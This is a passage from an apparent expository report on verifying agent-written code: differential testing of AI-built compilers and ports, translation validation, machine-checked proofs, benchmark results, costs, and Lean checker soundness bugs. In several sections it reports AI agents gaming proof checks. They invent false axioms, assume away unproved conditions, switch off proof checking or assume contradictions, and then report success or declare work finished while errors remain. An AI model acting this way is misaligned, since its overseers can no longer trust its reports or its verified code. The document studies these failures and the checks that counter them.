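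| Ladybird's JavaScript engine (part) | 25,000 lines | Two weeks, cost not given | Both the old program and test suites |

The agents first tested the C compiler with ordinary test suites, which let each agent work on a different failing test. But when the goal became compiling the Linux kernel, the agents all ran into the same bug at once. Carlini then had his harness compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, at least one file in the selection was involved, and recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed the search. Some errors appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the new compiler, so he also had to search for pairs. GCC supplied working parts rather than expected outputs. The check was whether the kernel worked, which gives little evidence about code that the kernel doesn't use.

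The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. When someone then ran it on randomly generated programs, it mistranslated 14 of 101 from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a newer generator. Regehr (2026), whose research group built both generators, wanted to see how much repair the compiler needed. He reduced each failing program and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM as references. Most of the 11 bugs Codex fixed involved conversions between signed and unsigned numbers or between 32-bit and 64-bit ones. Regehr compares them to the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully.

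After the repairs, about 200,000 new YARPGen programs produced no mistranslation, and neither did about 200,000 from Csmith. The Csmith programs had played no part in the repairs, so the $3/n$ rule puts the failure rate on such programs below about 1 in 67,000. This result bears on a criticism by the compiler engineer Lattner (2026), who read the source code and concluded in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler's design favoured passing tests and would not generalise well beyond them. For the subset of C that the two generators produce, 11 repairs were enough, though Regehr has no doubt that more bugs remain outside that subset.

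*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) gives much weaker evidence about another agent-written C compiler because it reused its tests. It compares three revisions of the compiler with Clang on the same 100 Csmith programs. Repairs eliminated all six mistranslations, but even 100 new programs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the compiler mistranslates fewer than 3% of such programs.

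Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so the same suite could run against both the old Zig program and the new Rust one. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for errors in it, including differences from the Zig source. Sumner merged the translation once the whole suite passed on all platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

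The translation still introduced 19 known regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a Zig assertion both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Release builds leave out the Rust assertion that replaced it, so they never added the file, although debug builds did. A reviewer comparing the two versions could easily overlook this, and the test suite missed it.

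The developers have fixed all 19. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so his account is not an independent audit. However, outside evidence supports the claim that Anthropic was already shipping the translation. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it contained a version of Bun newer than the latest public release.

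Ladybird used the strictest comparison. The translated part of its engine turns JavaScript into bytecode, simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. Kling required the Rust version to produce the same bytecode as the C++ version, byte for byte. The two versions' bytecode matched on 52,898 tests from test262, a standard JavaScript suite, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own. He also browsed the web with both versions side by side and compared their output on every script. Ladybird (2026) reported at the end of February that the Rust version was on by default on all platforms.

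Comparing bytecode reveals more than comparing printed output. Two different translations of a script may print the same result on one run and different results on another, but the same engine treats identical bytecode alike on every run. Each comparison therefore covers all possible executions of one script, though the scripts tested are only a sample. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent-written port of CompCert to the proof language Lean. On 18,807 programs, the port's intermediate code was identical to the original's after each of nine stages.

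### What agreement leaves unchecked

A bug in the reference makes a correct replacement look wrong. Suppose the old maximum function starts its running maximum at 0, so it returns 0 for [−1]. A correct new one returns −1, the harness reports a difference, and an agent told to remove all differences will reproduce the bug. Reproducing it is sometimes right, because customers may depend on the old behaviour. For this reason, McKeeman recommended comparing old and new compilers and flagging every difference, whether or not the old result was correct.

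Bun's translation carried over at least one such bug, an off-by-one error in a list of filenames. It became reachable only because a placeholder value in the new code had made the list's blocks too small. In another case, an improvement in the new code made a test fail. The test checked for an error when parsing a file containing 25,000 nested tables, but the new parser used less memory per level and read the file successfully.

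Even mature reference implementations have bugs. *GapForge* (2026) describes a test generator that found one silent mistranslation in GCC 14.3 and three in LLVM 19.1 with a day's worth of generated programs. Such errors are rare enough that when a new compiler and GCC differ on a valid program, the new compiler is more likely to be wrong.

Differences also arise where the specification permits more than one behaviour. The maximum function's specification covers only non-empty arrays. If the old function returns 0 for an empty array and the new one stops with an error, neither violates the specification. The comparison cannot show whether the tester should exclude empty arrays from the tests or add the 0 to the specification because callers depend on it.

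In C, the same problem can mislead a repair. One of the programs that Regehr gave to Codex contained undefined behaviour because of a faulty reduction, and Codex went badly wrong trying to fix a bug that didn't exist. He noticed and discarded the work. *CompCert4Lean* reports a comparison in which none of the 37 differences in output came from an error in the port. Two involved undefined behaviour, and 35 arose when code from CompCert or the port passed data to code from GCC, which uses different conventions for passing data.

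Comparing outputs doesn't test how a program produces them. Claude's C compiler generates slower code with all its optimisations on than GCC does with all of its optimisations off. It could also produce correct code for an early stage of starting Linux on some PCs, but the code exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage. The old version of Bun leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time it bundled a 60-module project, which comparing the bundles alone would not have revealed.

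These properties need their own checks. Kling ran speed benchmarks and found no slowdown, and Bun's team completed 11 rounds of security review after merging the translation. Requiring an exact match may also make the code less readable. Ladybird's Rust code imitates the structure of the C++ code in order to produce identical bytecode, and Kling plans to simplify the Rust code once the project can retire the C++ version.

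An old implementation can't check a feature it lacks. If the new maximum function can also skip missing values, the old one can check it only on arrays with no missing values. This is a reason to translate first and improve later, as Bun's team did. The old program can check a faithful translation, but each deliberate change in behaviour after that needs an expected result from another source.

### Proving two programs equivalent

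Translation validation replaces testing on a sample of inputs with a proof. After a compiler transforms a program, a separate tool tries to prove that the new version behaves like the original on every input. The proof covers only that translation, so the compiler doesn't need to be proved correct, and a compiler bug matters only if the tool accepts the resulting program.

Suppose a compiler takes the correct maximum function and replaces its "if larger, store it" step with a single machine instruction that keeps the larger of two numbers. The tool needs a statement that connects the two versions while they run, such as "at the start of each pass, both are at the same position $i$ and hold the same value of `best`". It then checks three things:

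1. The statement is true before the first pass, because both versions start with the first element.
2. If it is true before a pass, it is true afterwards. When $a[i]$ is larger than `best`, both versions store $a[i]$, and otherwise both keep the old value.
3. When the loop ends, the statement implies that both return the same result.

Together these steps cover arrays of every length without running either program. If the new version read the array from the end, it would still return the same results, but this connecting statement would be false partway through. The tool would need a different argument, and if it couldn't find one, it would reject a correct translation.

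The compiler can supply the connecting statements itself, as a certificate for a small checker to verify. Axon, a compiler written by a coding agent, does this for all its transformations, according to *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026). Its checker is proven to accept a new program only if it refines the original, meaning that it does only what the original allowed. Refinement suits specifications with gaps. If the original doesn't define what happens with an empty array, the new program may do anything in that case and still pass. CreLLVM, an earlier system for LLVM, also used certificates, and failed checks exposed four defects.

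Other tools work without certificates but cover fewer cases. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* notes that Alive2, a validation tool for LLVM, uses only bounded checks. Like a counterexample search over arrays up to some fixed size, these checks examine nothing beyond their limit.

The method's main requirements are the connecting statements, time to check each translation separately, and a precise mathematical description of both languages. Compiler transformations suit it because they are small and the compiler has information about what it changed. Bun would be far harder, because a proof would need formal descriptions of Zig and Rust, some account of the C++ that makes up about a fifth of Bun's code, and statements connecting hundreds of thousands of lines on each side.

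Even if new code is proved fully equivalent to the original, it will have every bug the original has. If the old maximum function returns 0 for [−1], the proof guarantees that the new one does too. Avoiding this requires a proof about the reference itself. For example, the reference for Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, is a model whose properties have been proved.

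## Machine-checked proofs: how code is proved to meet a specification

A proof about a single program shows that it meets a formal specification, which usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true when the program starts, and the postcondition is what must then be true when it finishes. For a function that returns the largest element of an array, the precondition is that the array isn't empty, and the postcondition is that the result occurs in the array and no element exceeds it.

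### Proving the maximum function correct

Here is the function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The `requires` and `ensures` lines give the precondition and postcondition, and `==>` means "implies".

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == best
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= best
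{
  best := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == best
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= best
  {
    if a[i] > best { best := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The proof has to cover arrays of every length, so it can't follow the loop pass by pass. It relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and again after each one. The three `invariant` lines together state that `best` is the maximum of the first $i$ elements. If $n$ is the length of the array and positions count from 0, the invariant is

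$$1 \le i \le n\ \land\ (\exists k < i.\ a[k] = \mathit{best})\ \land\ (\forall j < i.\ a[j] \le \mathit{best})$$

Four conditions then make up the proof:

1. The invariant is true at the start. At that point $i = 1$ and `best` is $a[0]$. The precondition gives $n \ge 1$, position 0 serves as $k$, and the only element examined so far equals `best`.
2. Each pass preserves it. Suppose the invariant is true and $i < n$, so another pass begins. If $a[i] > \mathit{best}$, the new `best` is $a[i]$. It occurs at position $i$, and every earlier element is at most the old `best`, so it is smaller than $a[i]$. If $a[i] \le \mathit{best}$, then `best` keeps its value, which still occurs where it did before and is at least as large as $a[i]$ too. Either way, the invariant is now true of the first $i + 1$ elements, and $i + 1 \le n$.
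3. It yields the postcondition at the end. The loop stops only when $i \ge n$. Together with $i \le n$, this gives $i = n$, and the invariant with $n$ in place of $i$ is the postcondition.
4. The loop ends. The quantity $n - i$ is a whole number that never becomes negative, and it falls by 1 on each pass.

Dafny also checks that the program never reads outside the array. Position 0 exists because $n \ge 1$, and position $i$ exists inside the loop because $i < n$.

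The faulty function that starts from 0 can't be proved correct. Suppose it sets both `best` and `i` to 0. Before the first pass it has examined no elements, so `best` can't be one of them, and condition 1 fails. A weaker invariant, "`best` is 0 or occurs among the first $i$ elements", satisfies conditions 1 and 2 but fails condition 3, because 0 might not be in the array. No other invariant would help, because the function returns 0 for [−1], which violates the postcondition. The proof therefore fails even if nobody thought to test negative numbers.

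Once someone has supplied the invariant, the conditions are routine. Finding it is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every program. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses the digits of an integer. Its loop removes the last digit of one number, `cur`, and appends it to another, `res`. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). Partway through, neither number looks much like the answer. The invariant in the accepted proof is that neither number is negative and that finishing the reversal from the current pair would give the expected result. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this proof of about 150 lines in roughly two minutes. The model had no access to the benchmark's own proof during the run, but that proof, which has nearly the same invariant, had been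 public for months.

### Solvers and kernels

Dafny turns the annotated function into formulas like the four conditions above and passes them to an SMT solver. A condition holds if the solver shows that no values make it false. The programmer writes the invariant but not the case analysis. Verus works the same way for Rust programs.

When the solver fails on a true condition, someone has to make the task easier, for example by strengthening the invariant or adding a lemma, a smaller statement with its own proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Verus proof in which giving the solver a larger budget didn't help, but breaking the claim into smaller lemmas did.

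In Lean and Rocq, the program is a mathematical definition and the claim about it is a theorem. The author writes tactics, commands such as "use induction" or "consider both cases". The system turns them into an explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Proving a program this way generally takes more work than using a solver, because the author has to guide the proof through cases like those in condition 2 or find a tactic that handles them.

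In return, the author gets a proof that other people can check. As Serbanuta and colleagues point out, anyone can re-check a Lean proof from its file, while a pass from Verus is a solver's result that nobody can re-check outside Verus. Their company, Asymptotic, verifies customers' code with Lean, so it has an interest in the comparison. With either tool, the result depends on the checking software being correct.

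Lean can also verify Rust programs after a tool called Aeneas translates them into Lean. Loops become recursive functions, and each arithmetic operation returns either a number or a failure, such as an overflow. A proof that the program always returns a correct result must therefore also rule out these failures. The proof is about the translation, so it applies to the Rust program only if the translation is faithful. Serbanuta and colleagues checked this with differential testing. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences from the Rust originals.

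### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may access only their own memory. The sender attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. The recipient works out from the program itself what needs proving, checks that the attached proof establishes exactly that, and only then runs the program. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the program still obeys the policy.

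Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the sender or the sender's tools, even if the sender is a language model. A correct checker will reject every wrong proof the model submits. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK. It relies on the same property, since the prover's result doesn't depend on who wrote the code. By contrast, the rate at which a test suite accepts wrong programs varies with the generator.

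The argument works only if the recipient decides what the proof must establish and what it may assume. Lean and Verus both let an author leave a gap in a proof to fill in later, and both accept axioms, which are statements taken as true without proof. An agent that can add axioms or change definitions can make almost anything provable. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives an example that would defeat the maximum function's specification. `IsGreatest` normally means that a value belongs to a set and nothing in the set exceeds it. If an agent redefines it to mean only that the value belongs to the set, the theorem looks unchanged, but a function that returns the first element now satisfies it.

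Sun and colleagues saw an agent do something similar after they removed the proofs from a verified cryptographic library, leaving 1,178 gaps, and asked it to restore them. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the conditions. A manual audit then found 11 proofs that relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of them false. One stated that any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on a curve. Another five proofs passed in their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere. The prompt had forbidden both practices. The agent did not break a third rule, against changing the specification under proof, in any of the 451 rounds because a program enforced it. The later version of the system, CryptoProver, enforces all three rules with automatic checks.

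In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so an inability to find genuine proofs doesn't explain the invented axioms.

Serbanuta and colleagues took similar precautions. Their agents could write only the proof, and the theorem and surrounding code had to stay byte-for-byte identical. Lean also had to report that the proof used no axioms beyond its three standard ones, and every accepted proof went through a second check in a clean copy of the project.

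### What a failed proof attempt shows

A proof attempt can fail on a correct program because the invariant is too weak. Suppose the invariant for the maximum function omits $i \le n$. The rest of the invariant still holds on every pass, but when the loop stops, we know only that $i \ge n$. The proof then can't rule out that `best` came from a position beyond the end of the array, so condition 3 fails. Adding $i \le n$ to the invariant completes the proof without changing the program.

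An attempt can also fail because the prover stops too early. Serbanuta and colleagues gave ten theorems to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, at several levels of reasoning effort. It proved all ten at the two highest levels, but at the lowest it stopped work on each theorem within about two minutes, without a proof.

A refutation is much more informative, because it proves the claim is false, often by giving a counterexample. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyProver, a system that therefore tries to prove either a statement or its negation. If it proves neither within its budget, the statement remains unresolved, and the attempt gives no evidence of a bug.

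Even a refutation doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong. In one run by Sun and colleagues, a counterexample showed that an intermediate specification written by the agent was false. The agent corrected the specification and left the program unchanged.

### What generators can now prove

Generators quickly got better at finding proofs in 2025 and 2026. Amrollahi and colleagues got no verdict on most of their programs, but later systems leave far fewer tasks unresolved.

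*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025) gives models a formal specification and requires them to write both a program and its proof. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed quality checks. On most tasks, models had five attempts, and they saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. The best-known results, 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9% respectively. The Lean figures also leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 41.8%.

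The three languages had different mixes of tasks, so these results can't show how much the language itself matters. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving models the same 77 textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications, in all three languages. A second language model then judged whether each verified solution used the requested algorithm without cheating. The table gives the percentage of solutions that passed each stage.

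| Model and check | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, accepted by the verifier | 55.8 | 26.0 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, also passed the second check | 40.3 | 24.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, accepted by the verifier | 49.4 | 14.3 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, also passed the second check | 42.9 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

Dafny was easiest for both models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its automation and high-level types, whereas Verus requires memory details and Lean requires explicit proof steps. But GPT-5.3 Codex had more solutions accepted in Lean than in Verus, so the order of difficulty partly depends on the model.

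Some of the solutions that failed the second check had bypassed the verifier, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others were correct programs that used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A proof covers only what is in the specification, and a specification of sorting, for instance, usually doesn't include a speed requirement.

By October 2026, these scores were largely out of date. VeriContest is a benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems, each with a Rust program and a Verus specification. It reported that the best model, GPT-5.5, produced an accepted Verus proof on its first attempt for only 13.95% of the problems. Serbanuta and colleagues restated the specifications in Lean as 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, 71% by the first official check and the rest by the seventh.

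The two results differ in language, model and number of attempts. To make them easier to compare, Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 (36%) on the first attempt and 49 within ten. This suggests that the newer model helped and that feedback from the verifier helped more. However, unlike the Lean proofs, which had no published counterpart, the Verus proofs had been public since May 2026, so Opus 5.5 may have seen them during training.

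The change is clear across two generations of the same small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the theorems it attempted in a ten-theorem sample, at any effort level. Haiku 5.5 proved eight at the lowest effort level and all ten at every other level.

Results on Verina, a set of 189 small Lean tasks, follow the same pattern. The nine models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved 25.4% of the tasks between them. EasyProver, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, later settled all 189, but it only had to prove or refute fixed statements, whereas the nine models also had to write programs. Some of EasyProver's results are probably refutations, because Zhao and colleagues cite a report of errors in 10% of Verina's specifications.

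Errors of this kind had an even larger effect on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 problems. A model starts from an English description, writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, models completed all of these steps for one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three coding agents, the best of which solved 59 problems. It also reported faults in 80 of the reference specifications, all of which the CLEVER team acknowledged. On problems where the specification and other supplied material were sound, the best agent succeeded 96.2% of the time.

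*AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% on DafnyBench, where the program is given and only proof hints are missing, up from 68% for the best model in June 2024. But it verified only 28.0% of the solutions on the hard part of a newer Dafny benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues generated statements about Rust programs translated into Lean, and EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each. They had asked for some false statements, so the success rate on true statements may be higher.

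Whole projects are also difficult to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converted 43 software repositories into Lean projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write all the functions and prove every specification. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. If its failures were spread at random, it would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of meeting all 63 specifications in an average-sized project, so the failures must be concentrated in certain projects.

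Ye and colleagues trace the concentration to shared invariants. The specifications left unproved in a project often depend on the same few missing invariants, and an agent that tries to prove each specification separately never finds them. In completed projects, helper lemmas made up a median of over 70% of the lines of proof, and most of these lemmas supported several specifications. Other agents proved specifications that needed no helper lemmas 84% of the time, compared with 51% for those that depended on a chain of four or more.

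Agents do much better when they work on one proof at a time. Lwin tested them on 100 theorems from 11 existing Lean projects, with the programs already written. Claude Code and Codex, without extra proving tools, solved between 93 and 100 under the benchmark's rules. A stricter rule on permitted axioms reduced this to between 82 and 89, partly because some lemmas already in the projects had gaps in their proofs. The agents in *Vero* were also older models, so its results may understate what the newest models can do with a whole project.

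### The cost of a proof

For decades, the main objection to proofs was the labour they required. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues put the effort at about 20 person-years. About 11 of these went into proving the kernel itself, and the rest into reusable tools and methods.

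Sun and colleagues verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. In 2026, Inc. Russia reported that an AI tool had done the work in half a day for less than $500, and that the same task had previously taken three specialists five months. It described the verified program as the Signal protocol, which the proof did not cover. Two of the researchers are affiliated with &Truth, a startup that develops automated verification.

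CryptoProver took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in model fees to complete the proof. Verus accepted 2,031 checks without an error, and the library's executable code was unchanged. The agent's proofs had about half as many lines as the human ones. The proof shows that the library computes what its specifications require, but it doesn't cover cryptographic security or whether an attacker could learn secrets by timing the computation.

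Sun and colleagues caution against a direct comparison with the human effort. The original project lasted five months, but nobody recorded the hours its three developers worked. CryptoProver also started with material people had prepared, including the specifications of the library's public functions, a collection of arithmetic facts and 48 axioms. People also chose the order in which it worked on the modules. The agent wrote the intermediate specifications and all the proofs connecting them. The $466.99 excludes the earlier campaign on the same library, which cost $1,452 and from which the researchers learned which checks they needed.

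The cost depends on both the model and its tools. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the same task with CryptoProver, but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55. The original model also attempted the task without CryptoProver's checks and tools. That run cost $1,117.17, and the model declared the work finished with seven errors remaining.

CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that had no earlier proof. The verification took 15 minutes and cost $4.14 once people had written and validated a formal version of the cipher's published standard. Sun and colleagues chose both libraries partly because they suited the method, so unfamiliar code may cost more.

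The cost is now modest for smaller programs. The 1,325 VeriContest proofs cost $1,792 in total, with a median of $1.20 each. The recorded cost fell to $643 when Serbanuta and colleagues ran a cheaper model on every theorem first and used Opus 5.5 only for the theorems it failed to prove, although some usage records were missing. *The Prover Is the Judge* puts the overall reduction in the cost of verified security software at roughly 20 to 40 times.

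These results do not show that agents could verify another kernel like seL4, or what it would cost. A kernel has shared state and hardware to model, and its proof needs project-wide invariants, which agents in *Vero* often failed to find. The effort needed to keep proofs up to date is also unknown. When a program changes, its proofs may need repair, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether their machine-written proofs will be practical to maintain as the library evolves.

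## What a checked proof takes on trust

A checked proof of the maximum function shows that the program returns the largest element of every non-empty array, provided that the proof checker, the compiler, the processor and several other things work correctly. The proof can't establish that they do. They make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to apply to the running program.

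| Layer | Effect of a fault |
|---|---|
| Logic and its axioms | If the axioms contradict one another, every statement has a proof, including false ones |
| Assumptions added for one proof | Any conclusion that uses a false assumption may be false |
| Proof checker or solver | An invalid proof can pass, and a faulty program with it |
| Formal description of the programming language | The theorem describes a program that behaves differently from the real one |
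| Compiler | Correct source code becomes incorrect machine code |
| Runtime, which manages memory and files for the program | The program can crash or corrupt its memory although its own code is correct |
| Operating system and other unverified code | The program meets inputs or responses that the proof ruled out |
| Hardware | A correct instruction produces a wrong result |

Faults in the logic, the assumptions or the checker can make the theorem false. If the fault is in a lower layer, such as the compiler, runtime or processor, the theorem is still true but the running program may not satisfy it. A mathematician who only wants the theorem can mostly ignore these lower layers, but the proof checker is also a compiled program that needs a runtime and a processor.

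Few projects prove every layer. The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. The security software in *The Prover Is the Judge* is compiled with GNAT, an Ada compiler built on GCC that has no correctness proof, so a compiler bug could invalidate a guarantee that holds for the source code. A verified compiler such as CompCert removes much of this risk, as does a proof about the compiled machine code.

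### Gaps that an author can leave

An author can get a false theorem past a bug-free checker by leaving a gap in the proof or adding an axiom. Such assumptions are also a legitimate way to describe things outside the program, such as what the operating system returns when the program reads a file.

Take the faulty maximum function that starts from 0. Dafny can prove that no element exceeds its result, but not that the result occurs in the array. One line at the end of the function removes the obstacle:

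```
assume {:axiom} exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == best;
```

Dafny now accepts the function, even though it still returns 0 for [−1]. A reviewer could easily find the assumption plausible, because it is true of every array that contains a non-negative number.

Other tools also allow unproved assumptions. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for any missing proof, and an `axiom` declaration adds a named assumption that later proofs can use. In SPARK, `pragma Assume` works like Dafny's `assume`, while `SPARK_Mode => Off` excludes a piece of code from proof. The prover then assumes that this code satisfies its contract.

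*The Prover Is the Judge* describes an agent that used SPARK to implement ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. When the agent couldn't prove some of the required conditions, it used `pragma Assume` to make the prover accept them without proof, then reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and the agent's instructions now forbid it. The agent then began switching off proof in many places with `SPARK_Mode => Off`.

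The project relies on written instructions and human review to prevent both, because some code, such as network handling, legitimately needs to be outside the proof. A list of the files allowed to use the setting would be easy to check automatically. The case for such a check is fairly strong, since the agent that restored the cryptographic library's proofs obeyed only the rule that a program enforced.

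### Listing what a proof assumes

Assumptions usually leave a trace. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, including those it inherits from other theorems. According to Lean's reference manual, three of these are standard and harmless:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one.
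- `Quot.sound` makes related items equal once they have been grouped together.

If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof of the theorem or of something it uses is unfinished. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that part of the proof relied on running compiled code, so trusting the theorem also requires trusting the compiler. Any other name is an axiom that somebody added, and the theorem is only as reliable as that axiom.

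The list is enough if the author was trying to write a valid proof. The manual's guidance on validating proofs separates such honest attempts from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. One reason for this caution is that a Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it, so it could interfere with the software that checks it. For proofs in the malicious category, the manual recommends a separate tool called comparator, which confirms that the proof establishes the intended statement and not an altered one.

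The ordinary display in Lean's editor is easier to fool. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, with the blue marks that normally indicate a checked theorem. The proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a string, not an error in the kernel's reasoning. Lean's developers fixed the function in the next version.

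### When the checker is wrong

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel had very few serious bugs for many years. Breitner, who works on Lean, describes a short spike in 2026, when AI models became good at finding such bugs. Lean 4.32.1 fixed one on 22 July. Patrick Hulin had found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean release notes, 2026). The bug let a program running in the same process as the kernel make it accept a proof of `False`, a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. Comparator was not vulnerable.

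A more serious case followed within days. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong.

The fault was in how the kernel handled nested data types, such as a tree whose branches are stored as a list of trees. The kernel replaces such a type with a simpler one that it generates itself. If the original type had a parameter that none of its data used, the replacement omitted it, so the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression placed there could lead to a proof of `False`. Lean's usual input stage would have caught the expression, but a program could send the definition straight to the kernel. On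 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

Independently written kernels are the standard defence against such mistakes. If each of two kernels missed one accidental error in a million, and their bugs were unrelated, both would miss about one in a trillion. However, Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but a different bug made the old version wrongly accept it. Someone had reported that bug, and nanoda's maintainers had fixed it a week before the Lean report.

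Multiplying the checkers' failure probabilities is misleading when a generator can tailor a proof to the checkers, because one usable bug in each is enough. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. According to Lean's notes on the repair, Comparator didn't protect against the kernel bug either, and users should update both kernels.

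A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these data types was ported from the official code. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official one. The checker is written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about it, and de Moura expects that completing the proof for these data types would have exposed the bug.

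These incidents don't show that agents routinely attack proof checkers. Breitner has yet to see an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. However, agents have left unproved assumptions in proofs unprompted, which takes much less ingenuity than exploiting a bug.

Solvers can be wrong too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that could invalidate proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. TBTL found and fixed the bug while testing its own verifier. Adding a second solver reduces this danger only if the tool requires both to agree. If the tool accepts a condition as soon as one solver reports it proved, a bug in either solver can let a false condition through.

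### Checkers with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded by encouraging more checkers and testing them against known failures. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers and tests. The arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a proof of `False`, which every correct kernel must reject. The proof exploits an inconsistency in how some kernels compare expressions.

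Some checkers also come with correctness proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. According to the theorem, any collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that all of it can be read as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be true, so con-leche can't accept one as long as set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

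The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, but this apparent circularity matters only if the proof happens to depend on a kernel bug. A bug in the Lean compiler or runtime, which con-leche needs to run, is a more practical danger. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust checker called con-ron, and used Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. An error in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such errors.

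Since version 4.35.0, `lake check --paranoid` has rechecked a project with five checkers: the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. Con-leche, the verified checker, is fast enough for everyday use. It checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds with eight threads. But de Moura says the current approach to external checking won't scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that people are already proposing.

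### Checking 17 million lines

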